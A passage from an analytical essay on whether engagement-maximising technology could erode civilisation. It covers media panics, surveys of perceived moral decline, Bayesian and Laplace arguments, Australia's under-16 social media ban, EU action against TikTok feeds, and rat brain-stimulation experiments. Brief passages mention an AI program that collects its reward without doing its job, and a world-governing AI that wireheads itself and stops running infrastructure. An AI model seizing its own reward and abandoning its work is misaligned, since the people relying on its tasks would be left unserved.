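Comic books followed the same pattern. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed them for juvenile delinquency, and his work helped bring in laws restricting them. Senator Estes Kefauver, who was building a national career, led an investigation into comics the same year. Teenage aggression continued, and adults later blamed it on video games, YouTube and song lyrics.

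Orben traces much of the alarm to a belief that technology changes society while society can do little to change technology. In one survey 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop. The case for wirehead collapse depends on a similar premise, that nothing will halt the decline in time, so anyone who finds that premise obvious has some reason to check why it seems so.

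On Orben's account, though, people stopped worrying about radio because they had something newer to worry about, not because researchers had shown it to be harmless. The fact that nobody now fears for radio listeners is therefore weaker evidence of radio's harmlessness than it seems. Orben also doesn't think every alarm is false. She writes that if truly harmful technologies do not exist yet, it is only a matter of time until they do, and she complains that research which starts from scratch each time will be too slow to catch one. By the time the evidence is in, people may have built so much around the product that changing it is very expensive.

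### Why the young always seem worse

Media panics usually come with a belief that children are worse than they used to be. Protzko and Schooler (2019), in *Kids these days*, trace such complaints back to at least 624 BCE and report five studies on what causes them. They asked 1,824 Americans whether children respect their elders more or less than when the participants were young. They asked another 1,500 people a similar question about enjoyment of reading, and 134 people one about intelligence. On average, participants thought that respect and enjoyment of reading had declined but intelligence had not.

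In all three cases, people who were high on a trait were the most likely to think children lacked it. Protzko and Schooler measured how well read people were by how many real authors they could pick out of a list that included false names. Well-read people were more convinced that children no longer enjoy reading, and political conservatism made no difference to this. People who did well on a vocabulary test were more likely to think children were getting less intelligent, although intelligence scores in the United States had been rising.

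Protzko and Schooler attribute this partly to memory. People who love reading now remember loving it as children, assume other children did too, and compare today's children with that memory. To test this idea, they gave 1,500 people the author test and then told them, at random, that they had scored in the top or bottom 15% of the population. Those told they had scored low remembered enjoying reading less as children, which in turn weakened their belief in a decline. This indirect effect was tiny, with a coefficient of 0.009, and the feedback had no detectable direct effect on the belief. So the experiment supports the mechanism but gives little reason to think it explains most of the complaints.

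Protzko and Schooler's argument from history also proves less than they suggest, because it shows only that some complaints about the young were wrong. They reason that if people had been right to complain for 2,500 years, children would have been getting steadily worse for millennia, which is highly unlikely. But a habit such as reading can spread for a century and decline in the next, so some of the complaints could still have been accurate. Protzko and Schooler accept that they cannot rule out real declines.

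In a later study, *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023), Protzko and Schooler asked 1,500 Americans which of 24 things were contributing to the decline of the young. Social media came top at 73%, compared with 31% for television, 5% for radio and 2% for novels. Only about 1% chose ballroom dancing, though a writer in 1843 had urged readers to protect the innocence of the young by not letting them waltz. The more recent a thing was, the more people tended to blame it (a correlation of 0.67). People were also 56% more likely, on average, to blame something they had not grown up with.

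Unfamiliarity explains little of the alarm about social media, however. Among people who had not grown up with it, 74% blamed it, compared with 66% of those who had. Participants were also told that children were in decline before being asked for the causes, so the percentages don't measure how many would have complained unprompted. Protzko and Schooler do not say whether any of the 24 things does harm.

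### Is the decline an illusion?

The largest body of evidence that people perceive declines that haven't happened is about kindness and honesty. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions about whether people's morals had changed, which pollsters had asked about 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, a majority thought morals had got worse, and people were about as likely to think so at the end of that period as at the start. Surveys in 59 other countries gave similar results.

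The two psychologists then examined 107 questions about how people were behaving at the time, such as whether the respondent had recently let a stranger go ahead in a queue. Almost 4.5 million people had answered these between 1965 and 2020. If morals had been declining, people should have reported worse behaviour over time, but their answers hardly changed. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in answers.

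In a further study, 387 Americans rated how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at five dates, on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.27 for people in 2021, 4.96 for people in the year the participant turned 20, and 5.13 for people in the year the participant was born. It was 5.14 for 20 years before the participant's birth and 5.05 for 40 years before. Whatever their age, participants thought the decline had begun at about the time they were born. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear more bad than good about strangers, which makes the present look grim, and that bad memories fade faster than good ones, which makes the past look better than it was. Neither process can have much effect on how participants rate years they don't remember.

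The pattern of beliefs is solid. In Clearer Thinking's *Replication of a study from "The illusion of moral decline"* (2024), 533 new participants answered the same questions, and all four of the main findings held. But this confirms only that people believe in a decline that starts around their birth. Whether they are wrong depends on the 107 questions, and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander disputes those in *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*

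Alexander points out that most of the questions cover only about 2000 to 2015, which is not what people usually mean by the good old days. One of the few older series asks whether other people are trustworthy, and the share of Americans who think so fell from about 45% to 30% over about fifty years. Mastroianni and Gilbert still count this as negligible, because the year explains only 0.8% of the variation. Alexander suspects that this way of measuring makes large changes look small, but says he is not enough of a statistician to be sure.

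A short calculation supports him. When 37.5% of people answer yes to a question, the variance of the answers is 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.234. If the yearly average falls evenly from 45% to 30%, the variance of those averages is 0.15² ÷ 12, or about 0.0019, which is 0.8% of the variance of the answers. The share of trusting people has fallen by a third, yet the year explains almost none of the variation, because people differ so much from each other in any one year. By the same arithmetic, 0.3% of the variation on an evenly split yes-or-no question would allow a shift of nine or ten percentage points. The surveys are good evidence against a rapid moral collapse, but they would not rule out a slower decline that people could notice over a lifetime.

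Alexander offers another reason why the decline seems to start at birth. People learn their standards as children, and later generations are not trying to meet them. Somebody born in 1940 whose parents taught that good people go to church and work hard would have seen church membership fall from 75% to 50% by 2020, and the share of prime-age men outside the labour force rise from 3% to 12%. That person correctly remembers things getting worse by 1940 standards, though somebody with 2020 standards may not mind.

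All of this is about morals, which could improve in a society even as its skills declined. One finding comes closer to capability, which includes the ability to work together. Mastroianni and Gilbert cite an analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an experimental game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Players cooperated more in 2017 than in 1956, though most people believe that cooperation fell.

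### What an alarm is worth as evidence

Suppose that people do raise the alarm about every new pleasure, dangerous or not. How much a warning should change anyone's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which compares the chance of hearing the warning if the danger is real with the chance of hearing it if there is no danger:

likelihood ratio = P(alarm | danger) ÷ P(alarm | no danger)

To take account of the warning, one multiplies the prior odds of danger by this ratio. If people sound the alarm 95% of the time whether or not the danger is real, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.95, or 1, and the odds stay the same. The alarm is then not evidence of either danger or safety.

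An example with invented numbers shows how the history of media panics should affect a worried person's beliefs. She starts by giving wirehead collapse a 2% chance, or odds of 1 to 49. She then notices that many people are anxious about feeds and chatbots. She assumes this anxiety is five times as likely if the danger is real, so she moves to odds of 5 to 49, or about 9%. Then she reads about Preston's radio addicts and decides that people would be just as anxious if the danger weren't real. She should go back to 2%, but nothing she has read gives her a reason to go lower.

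The warning from Sandberg and Moynihan likewise removes a reason for believing the conjecture, and anyone who believes it mainly because many people are worried should become much less confident. It does not affect evidence that would exist whether or not anyone worried, such as a fall in test scores. A specific warning can also be stronger evidence than widespread worry. An engineer who reports, from a company's own data, that users keep trying and failing to quit an app would be less likely to say so if it were untrue.

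### Ten alarms and no collapse

A sceptic can do better by counting outcomes. If people have predicted disaster ten times and disaster has never come, that is a track record, and it does bear on the eleventh prediction. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of an event from a record like this. If the event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Ten alarms without a collapse give:

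(0 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2) = 1/12, or about 8%

The rule treats the risk in each trial, *p*, as fixed but unknown, and starts by giving every value from 0 to 1 the same weight. The chance of ten trials without a collapse is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, so each uneventful trial makes the high values of *p* less plausible. The estimate is the average of *p* under the new weights:

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)¹⁰ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)¹⁰ d*p* = (1/132) ÷ (1/11) = 1/12

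Most of the 8% estimate for the chance of losing civilisation comes from the starting assumption. With no trials, Laplace's rule gives 1/2, which is absurdly high for the chance that the first novel or radio set would bring down a society. Somebody who started at 1%, as if they had already seen 98 harmless cases, would only drop to 1/110, or 0.9%, after ten more. A clean record should lower people's estimates, but a record this short cannot do much to settle how large the risk is.

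The rule also requires comparable cases, and it is hard to find ten. Nobody ever built Stapledon's skullcaps, so they provide no example of a society surviving the technology. Radio and comic books did spread, but Preston and Wertham predicted nervous or delinquent children, not the end of civilisation. Reaching "ten alarms without a collapse" therefore requires combining the technologies from the media panics with the novelists' predictions.

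The argument also assumes that the risk stays constant. Suppose instead that each new technology is twice as dangerous as the one before, and that the first carries a risk of one in 10,000. A society would have about a 90% chance of getting through the first ten unharmed, and the eleventh would carry a risk of about 10%. If it did get through the first ten, its historians would find no past harm to warn them about the eleventh. Miller and Yudkowsky both expect artificial rewards to keep getting stronger, so they would deny that the risk is constant.

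We also need deadlines to judge whether past alarms were false. Mastroianni and Gilbert open with the historian Livy, who lamented the collapse of Roman morals more than 2,000 years ago. The western Roman empire fell some five centuries later. It seems fair to count Livy's lament as a false alarm, but only because five centuries is too long to wait. Few of the people who have raised alarms since have named a date, and a prediction that feeds will weaken a society over three generations cannot yet be judged wrong.

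Finally, a civilisation that had collapsed would not be keeping the record. If a hundred civilisations each faced ten temptations, with a 20% chance of succumbing to each one, about eleven would survive. Their historians would see ten alarms and no collapse, and would use Laplace's rule to estimate the risk from the next temptation at 1/12, or about 8%, when the true risk was 20% each time.

This objection applies in full only to a collapse of every society. If one country had ruined itself with novels or radio serials, its neighbours would have noticed and written about it. The lack of any well-known example is therefore reasonable evidence that entertainment does not often bring down individual societies. It is much weaker evidence about a product that reaches every country at once, the case that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

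### What the defenders say

People who take the conjecture seriously can accept all of this history and still deny that it refutes it, because how somebody came to hold a belief does not settle whether the belief is true. A child who fears wasps only because a parent did is still right that wasps sting.

They can also explain the recurrence differently. If Miller is right that evolved minds pursue fitness cues, the weakness is permanent, and each improvement in the cues gives people something new to fear. People would then make the same complaint in every generation about a different culprit, as they have. A groundless preconception and a permanent vulnerability would produce much the same complaints, so nobody can tell from the complaints which one produced them.

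Some of the famous false alarms were partly right. The blogger algon33 goes through the usual examples in *the doomers were right*. Socrates thought books would harm people's memories, and educated people did stop reciting epic poems by heart. Critics called coffee houses a threat to the social order, and revolutionaries did meet in them. Machines did put textile workers out of work. The blogger also claims that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, but offers no evidence, and the effects of television on viewers are harder to measure than the blogger implies.

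These were mostly good trades. algon33 agrees, and grants that the prophets exaggerated and got many details wrong. But the people who would have minded the losses are dead, and their descendants judge by other standards, as Alexander argues they do about morals. Hardly anyone today misses being able to recite the *Iliad*. An old fear may sound comic because the harm never came, or because it came and people stopped caring.

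The examples show that a society can lose a particular skill much as the pessimists predicted. They give little support to the claim that engagement-maximising technology could erode a civilisation's resilience, since writing surely improved it.

The usual list of panics is also a biased sample. People who compile one choose alarms that now seem silly, such as those about coffee and the waltz, and leave out warnings that proved right, such as those about tobacco and leaded petrol. This makes the sceptics' record look better than it is. Estimating how often alarms about new products prove justified would require a fair sample of both kinds.

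The track record of earlier alarms would matter least if products that learn from each user were different in kind from everything before them. A radio station sent every child in the city the same serial at the same hour, whereas a recommender system selects what to show each user. If that difference is important enough, the earlier alarms don't count as relevant trials, and there is very little data to which Laplace's rule can be applied.

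People have made this kind of argument before, which counts against the defenders. In 1935 Sidonie Gruenberg, the director of the Child Study Association of America, argued that radio was worse than earlier media because "no locks will keep this intruder out". As Orben notes, Gruenberg had seen the pattern herself. She listed the cinema, the car, the telephone, sensational newspapers, comics and cheap paperbacks as earlier invaders of the home that had frightened parents, but she still worried about radio. She was right that radio was new in the way she described, but the novelty seems to have mattered less than she feared.

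A defender of the fear therefore has to explain why learning from each user would matter more than entering the home did. The best answer is probably that a recommender can respond to one person's boredom. When a child tired of crime serials on the radio, the station had no way of knowing. When somebody tires of a kind of clip, a recommender records the loss of interest and tries another kind. If this stops people from growing out of feeds as they grew out of radio serials, the relevant record begins with the first personalised feeds, about two decades ago, and is too short to be reassuring.

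## The case that societies adapt or lose nothing

Even if people never tire of feeds the way they tired of radio serials, they could learn to resist them or pass laws that make feeds less compelling. Some writers go further and argue that a society that gave in to artificial rewards might be no worse off. Both positions accept that the rewards are attractive but deny that they lead to collapse.

### Resisters who inherit the earth

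Miller thinks most intelligent species die out from pursuing pleasure, but he expects some people to resist. He argues that because personality is partly heritable, families that resist the Great Temptation will leave more descendants than families that don't. Over generations, he expects those descendants to become more self-controlled and conscientious, and to abhor drugs, contraception and virtual entertainment. He thinks this has already begun among Christian and Muslim fundamentalists and anti-consumerism activists, who avoid the entertainment that absorbs everyone else, and he predicts that such "practical-minded breeders will inherit the earth". He gives no figures for any of these groups, and anti-consumerism activists are not known for having more children than other people.

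Turchin and Denkenberger, who left open whether natural selection has enough time to work, expect it to favour minds that run more on rules and less on pleasure. A standard formula from animal breeding gives a rough idea of how long it would need:

R = h² × S

R is the change in a trait's average over one generation. S is the difference between the parents' average and the population's average, with each parent counted once per child. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genes parents can pass on. Suppose resistance to temptation has a heritability of 0.3, and parents are on average 0.1 standard deviations more resistant than the population. Resistance then rises by 0.03 standard deviations a generation, so it takes about 33 generations, or 1,000 years, to rise by one standard deviation.

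After that rise, a product that could once overwhelm the least resistant 10% of people would overwhelm only about 1%. But the rise would take about 1,000 years, in which a company testing one new design a week would have tested 52,000. The formula also assumes that people who succumb have fewer children, so resistance would rise only if the harm continued for centuries.

Alcohol may be a case of evolved resistance. Gene variants common in East Asia make drinking unpleasant, because a toxic breakdown product accumulates in the body, and carriers are less likely to become dependent on alcohol. Turchin and Denkenberger have this backwards when they write that people of East Asian origin lack protective enzymes. Geneticists disagree about whether drinking caused the gene variants to spread, but the spread took thousands of years either way.

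Parents pass on customs as well as genes, and customs can spread faster. Suppose 1% of a population rejects artificial rewards, brings up its children to do the same, and grows 3% a year faster than everyone else. The ratio of resisters to others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 3% a year, so resisters make up half the population when 1.03ᵗ = 99, after about 155 years. A lead of 3% is high but possible. The Amish of North America, who restrict many modern technologies, double their numbers about every 20 years. If more children left the group and the lead fell to 1%, resisters would take about 460 years to reach half the population.

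Adults can also copy each other without waiting for children to grow up. In the last row of the table, imitation gives the resisters a lead of 20% a year, a figure invented for the comparison.

| How resistance spreads | Assumption | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | Parents average 0.1 standard deviations above the population | Resistance rises by one standard deviation | 1,000 years |
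| Genes, under extreme selection | Only the most resistant 38% have children | Resistance rises by one standard deviation | 100 years |
| Upbringing | Resisters grow 3% a year faster | Resisters go from 1% to half | 155 years |
| Upbringing, with many children leaving | Resisters grow 1% a year faster | Resisters go from 1% to half | 460 years |
| Imitation | Resisters grow 20% a year faster | Resisters go from 1% to half | 25 years |

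Feeds driven by machine learning went from a novelty to a daily habit for billions of people in less than twenty years. Genetic change and differences in family size are too slow to match that pace. Anyone who expects societies to adapt in time therefore has to rely on customs, institutions and laws, which can spread almost as fast through imitation.

Even if Miller's prediction came true, it would not be very reassuring. He describes one population replacing another, and the new one might not keep the old one's skills. The Amish, for example, usually end formal schooling at about 14. They would probably cope better than their neighbours with a month without electricity, but they don't train the engineers who could restore it.

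### Choosing one's surroundings

People can also resist a temptation by arranging in advance to avoid it. In a comment under *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that people who find chocolate bars too tempting can choose workplaces without a vending machine that sells them. He wrote that economists have modelled many such situations and keep concluding that it is enough to give people ways of controlling themselves. He allowed one exception, when people tend to underestimate their self-control problems. People have a self-control problem when they use something more than they would choose to on reflection or in advance.

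The exception may cover many cases. Another reader replied that nearly every treatment for addiction starts with patients admitting they had underestimated the problem. A third complained that supermarkets put sweets beside the checkout, where customers cannot avoid them. In theory a rival supermarket could attract those customers by hiding its sweets, and this has happened to some extent. In 2014 Lidl and Tesco removed sweets from their British checkouts.

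Changing one's surroundings to avoid temptation is harder when the temptation is on a phone. A worker can get away from the chocolate machine at work by changing jobs, but they will get the new employer's messages on the same phone as their social media feed. Teenagers have even less choice, since they can't easily pick a school where nobody uses Instagram.

The variety of pleasures that reassures Turchin and Denkenberger might well stop people from pursuing a single pleasure until they starve, but it doesn't protect the time they spend practising skills. An evening divided between a game, a serial and a video feed leaves no more time for reading than an evening spent on one of them, and the variety may even keep people from getting bored and stopping.

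Technology could also strengthen resistance, which would undermine the premise that temptation always improves faster. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest a brain upgrade that would let people explore pleasures without risking addiction. The philosopher David Pearce, who has argued since the 1990s for using biotechnology to abolish suffering, discusses a less distant example in *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering* (2026). GLP-1 drugs, developed for diabetes, also reduce cravings, and he believes they weaken the drive to obtain a reward while leaving most of the pleasure intact. He offers no evidence that they help people use their phones less, but a drug that did would spread much faster than genetic resistance.

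### Gin and cigarettes

Turchin and Denkenberger write that societies have generally dealt with a new pleasure by banning it or accepting a milder form. They contrast France, where people have long drunk wine, with northern peoples whom vodka devastated. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly observed that distilled liquor led to several generations of serious abuse wherever it arrived, before people partly adapted.

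Heavy drinking of cheap gin spread through London in the early eighteenth century, and the worst of it in England lasted about a generation. Parliament passed its first act against gin in 1729. In 1736 it tried something close to prohibition, but it set the price of a licence so high that most sellers ignored the law. A more moderate act in 1751 tightened control over who could sell spirits, and drinking fell steeply during the following decade. The act was not the only cause, because the government also stopped distillers from using grain in 1757 after bad harvests.

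Adapting to tobacco took longer. Cigarettes became common in the United States in the first half of the twentieth century, but the Surgeon General did not issue his report on smoking and health until 1964. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 12% in 2022. The number of smokers per 100 non-smokers therefore fell from 72 to 14, or roughly 3% a year. That is no faster than the resisters grow in the calculation above, even though taxes, advertising bans, warnings and smoke-free offices all discouraged smoking. Smoking fell this far within one lifetime because most adults were already non-smokers in 1965.

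Both cases show that a society can turn against a pleasure that millions of people enjoy. Tobacco is the less reassuring precedent for feeds, because smoking kills people without first making them much worse at their jobs. Legislators, doctors and campaigners could smoke heavily and still organise against smoking. A product that damaged attention or the ability to work together would also weaken society's response to it. In the toy model, this feedback turned decline into collapse.

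One pleasure can also displace another. Turchin and Denkenberger report that Russians have been drinking less, and suggest that social networks and games gave them better alternatives. Drinking less is good for their health, but a believer in wirehead collapse would say that they had only replaced one harmful pleasure with another.

### Australia's minimum age

Governments have begun to treat feeds somewhat like alcohol. Australia's government defends its age limit for social media by comparing it to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Since 10 December 2025, the law has required platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty, but platforms that systematically fail to comply can be fined up to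 49.5 million Australian dollars. The government announced in June that it planned to double that maximum, as Xinhua reported in *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The law may not survive in its present form. In November the High Court heard two constitutional challenges, one from a rights group and one from Reddit, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026).

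The country's online regulator surveyed parents and children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again about three months later. Most of these results come from the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), and the figures for use with or without an account come from Xinhua's report on the same survey:

| Survey answer | Before | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
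| Child uses a social media platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child says most children of the same age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Child says those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parent is unaware that the child used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |

About a fifth of the accounts had gone, but use hardly fell. Children had little need to evade age checks, since half of those who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Children also reported sending messages and playing online games more often than before. Most noticed little or no change in their well-being or in what they did offline. This result matters most for the conjecture, because a ban protects human capability only if children spend some of the freed hours on reading, sport or company, and there was little sign of that in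 the first three months.

Later figures are no better for the ban. Meta had removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by the end of November 2026, The Straits Times reported in *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026), but one child can have several. Researchers at two Australian universities surveyed 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 in July 2026. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) reports that 105 had kept or opened at least one account since the ban, and that their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. The sample is small, and comparing different groups more than two years apart could hide a modest effect in either direction.

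Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Why Bans Fail*. They found that only about one in four Australians aged 14 and 15 was complying with the ban, while teenagers said they would need about two-thirds of their peers to stop before they stopped themselves. Teenagers also saw those who complied as less popular, so the people others copy tended to stay online. In their summary of the paper, the researchers say compliance is more likely to shrink than to grow. It seems to have fallen to 6% by the middle of 2026, according to a Chinese news report on their follow-up by 柳 (2026), *社媒禁令1年了，澳大利亚孩子放下手机了吗？*.

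This is a problem for the calculation in which 1% of the population grows into half, because that calculation gives resisters the same advantage however few they are. If most people resist only when their friends do, a small minority scattered among everyone else will shrink, while a large one will grow without much help. The Amish avoid the problem by living among other Amish. A law might solve it for a whole country, but the law would have to raise compliance past the tipping point, and Australia's has not come close to doing so.

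The ban could still do more for younger children, though it will take several years to find out. Parents of those aged 10 to 12 said they felt less pressure to go along with what other parents allow. A child who was eight when the ban began has no account to lose, and may reach 13 among classmates who never opened one.

### Europe and the design of the feed

The European Union has challenged the design of the platforms. In February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok had breached the Digital Services Act with an infinite scroll that could push people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July it made a similar accusation against Facebook and Instagram over autoplay and infinite scroll (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*).

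In November the Commission turned to the recommender system itself. It wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time to choose what to recommend, and to give more weight to what users explicitly say they prefer, according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". It can respond before a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue. Officials said they knew of no other regulator that had taken such action, Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*.

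Australia's age limit tries to keep some people away from the feed but leaves it as attractive as before. A recommender that no longer relied on viewing time would do less to maximise engagement for everybody, including adults, and no teenager would have to be the first in the class to give it up. In the toy model, this change directly lowers the attraction of artificial rewards. However, companies might find another measure that served them as well, since counting likes or return visits can also reward whatever keeps people hooked.

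More than forty American states sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that it designed features to keep children on Facebook and Instagram. Lawsuits can make a design expensive even where no statute forbids it, but they address harm that people have already suffered.

These responses are slow compared with weekly product tests. The Commission opened its TikTok investigation more than two years before the November findings, which are still preliminary. But governments have reacted faster than they did to tobacco: recommender-driven short video became a mass habit only in the late 2010s, and they were restricting it within a decade. Jedlička's expectation that people would react has therefore held up so far. It is less clear whether the reactions work, since the one law with measured results has changed children's accounts much more than their habits.

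### Pearce's defence of engineered happiness

Pearce would see much of this alarm as a failure of imagination. He argues that people reject the idea of lifelong happiness because they can picture it only as soma, the pacifying drug in Huxley's *Brave New World*, or as a rat pressing a lever. In his 2026 essay, he adds a third picture, an AI program that collects its reward without doing its job.

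His proposal differs from all three. Each person's mood tends to return to a usual level, which he calls the hedonic set-point. Twin studies attribute 40% to 60% of the differences in people's long-term well-being to genes, so Pearce wants to raise the set-point by editing them. People would still have better and worse days, and would still care which they had, but the worse days would no longer be miserable.

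He has two pieces of evidence that happiness need not make people idle. Some people are unusually cheerful, and they work, think and keep up friendships as well as anyone. And when electrodes relieve severe depression, patients return to their jobs and relationships instead of demanding more current. Neither quite proves his point, because the cheerful people might be cheerful partly because their lives are going well, and relieving an illness differs from raising a healthy person's mood far above the usual range.

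Still, the main argument for wirehead collapse doesn't apply to the proposal. A feed competes with homework because the pleasure comes only while someone is watching. A student with a higher set-point would enjoy the evening more whether she watched videos or did her homework, so the change would give her no reason to prefer the videos. In his original essay, *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering* (1999), Pearce even expected people to become more active, since drugs that boost dopamine tend to increase exploration and the search for novelty.

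Pearce accepts that a genetic change that raised pleasure but removed motivation would produce creatures who felt content and did nothing, and he agrees that this would be wireheading in the bad sense. Turchin and Denkenberger share the worry. They recommend pleasures that are "good enough but not too good", and suggest coffee as a model.

Pearce shows that a very happy society could remain capable, but not that a society absorbed in feeds would lose nothing. A company selling attention has no reason to raise anyone's mood while the app is closed, so none of this justifies existing products.

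### The experience machine

The best-known argument against treating pleasure as all that matters comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Users would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend, and would not remember having chosen the tank. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life. He argued that we want to do things as well as experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, which nobody floating in a tank can be, and to have contact with a world that people did not make.

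If Nozick is right, a society could lose something important without anyone feeling worse. But people might be reluctant to plug in because they distrust the machine or are attached to the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested the second possibility by reversing the thought experiment. He asked people whether they would leave for the real world if they learned that their whole life so far had been a simulation. Many chose to stay. If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick supposed, more of them should have wanted to leave.

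The argument has limited force against either Pearce or a video feed. Pearce's happy people would write real novels, and someone watching a feed knows that it is a feed and can log off. The machine more closely resembles an AI companion that a user takes for a friend, because the user may wrongly believe that the friendship is mutual.

Nozick also told readers to ignore the question of who would service the machines if everyone plugged in. He could reasonably set it aside because he was asking what is valuable, but it may be the most important question for a civilisation.

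### Who services the machines

One answer is that other machines would. On this view, human capability is mainly a means to food, shelter, medicine and knowledge. If machines supply those, people can forget how to do long division or set a bone without harm, just as they forgot how to recite the *Iliad*. AI systems already write software and prove new theorems, so machines are no longer limited to physical and routine work. Human capability would fall, but civilisational resilience might hold steady or even improve. For example, a power grid that robots could restart overnight would be safer than one that depends on a few hundred ageing engineers.

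The argument is weak on what happens when the machines fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the systems a society depends on have a 1% chance of a serious breakdown each year. The chance of an unrepaired breakdown within a century is about 5% if people can repair 95% of breakdowns, and about 63% if they can repair none. The machines are equally reliable in both cases, and everyday life would look the same until the first breakdown.

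Machines could repair each other as long as the repairer did not share the fault, but copies of one AI model probably would share it. Turchin and Denkenberger describe an extreme version, in which a single AI that governs the world wireheads itself. It finds a way to give itself unlimited reward and stops doing anything else. Transport, household robots and medical implants might then stop too, and the people who depended on them could do nothing about it.

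People also need enough skill to notice that something is wrong, which is easier for some kinds of work than others. A computer can check each step of a formal proof, so nobody has to take the conclusion on trust. No such check exists for advice on how to run an economy for the next thirty years, and a population that had stopped thinking about such questions would have little basis for judging the advice. Battu's hospital faces a small version of this problem when a new disease arrives.

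A society would not need everyone to keep these skills. Airline pilots spend most of a flight supervising an autopilot, and airlines send them to simulators to practise for emergencies they rarely face. The same could work for surgeons, farmers and grid engineers if somebody paid to maintain skills that looked useless in most years. This is a good reason to reject the strongest form of the conjecture, that machines can do nothing to save a civilisation whose people have become less capable. But paying for simulators makes sense only if the lost skills mattered.

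Relying on machines to do the work could make it harder for people to adapt, because it could remove one of the main things that preserve human skill, which is compulsory practice. In the toy model, a small amount of this practice at school and work was enough to prevent complete collapse. If machines do the work, employers have no reason to require the practice, and schools may find it harder to justify. Turchin and Denkenberger also expect people living on a basic income to have more free time and to fill it with easy pleasures.

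Finally, anyone who says that nothing of value would be lost has to show that people get something in return. That is doubtful if they use a product without much enjoying it, which can happen because the brain produces wanting and liking separately. Pearce's two essays show how easily wanting can be mistaken for liking. In 1999 he called the rat at its lever "blissed-out", but in 2026, citing later research on wanting and liking, he called it "urgently miserable". Even if the machines kept such a creature fed and healthy indefinitely, it would still have lost more than it gained.

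## Do artificial rewards override other needs in animals and people?

The experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains began with an accident. In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University in Montreal, were putting electrodes into rats' brains to study an area involved in sleep. One electrode missed its target. In a 1956 article, partly reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, Olds describes how the rat kept returning to the corner of its box where it had received a mild shock to the brain. By rewarding it with small shocks for each step in the right direction, the experimenters could steer it to almost any spot they chose.

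Olds and Milner (1954), *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, then let rats switch on the current themselves by pressing a lever. The septal area is near the front of the brain. The paper's best-known figure is 1,920 presses an hour, or about one every two seconds. The first rat to use the lever was slower, pressing once every five seconds, or about 720 times an hour. When the experimenters turned the current off after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

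No rats died in the original experiments, according to The Conversation, though in the popular version of the story they pressed until they starved. Turchin and Denkenberger repeat that version and cite the 1954 paper for it. Olds did see a hungry rat pass up a meal. He withheld food from it for 24 hours, then put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms and stimulation halfway down the right one. It stopped for the stimulation every time and never reached the mash.

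### How strong the reward is

In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) tested whether the rats were pressing because they sought the current or because being in a small box made them compulsive. He had them run a maze for the current. Their first run of the day, before they had received any stimulation, took an average of over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth. They had evidently remembered the reward and were hurrying to get it.

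He also measured how much pain the rats would accept. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross an electrified grid to reach another. Well-fed rats tolerated far more painful foot shocks to reach stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without eating did to reach food. In some cases the drive for stimulation seemed at least twice as strong as hunger.

How often rats pressed a lever for stimulation depended on where the electrode was. They pressed about 200 times an hour for stimulation at the front of the forebrain, often around 5,000 times for the back of the hypothalamus, and up to 7,000 times for one part of the midbrain. The site also affected whether they tired of it. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. But a rat could tire of stimulation in the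 septal area, the region most closely associated with the famous discovery. One rat pressed 1,000 times in an hour when it had the lever for only an hour a day, but when it had the lever for 24 hours it pressed only 1,000 times in total, or about 42 times an hour.

### Half an hour to eat

Some rats did starve themselves in a later experiment, but their access to food was limited. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, offered stimulation during the only time each day when the rats could eat. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent that time on stimulation and lost weight.

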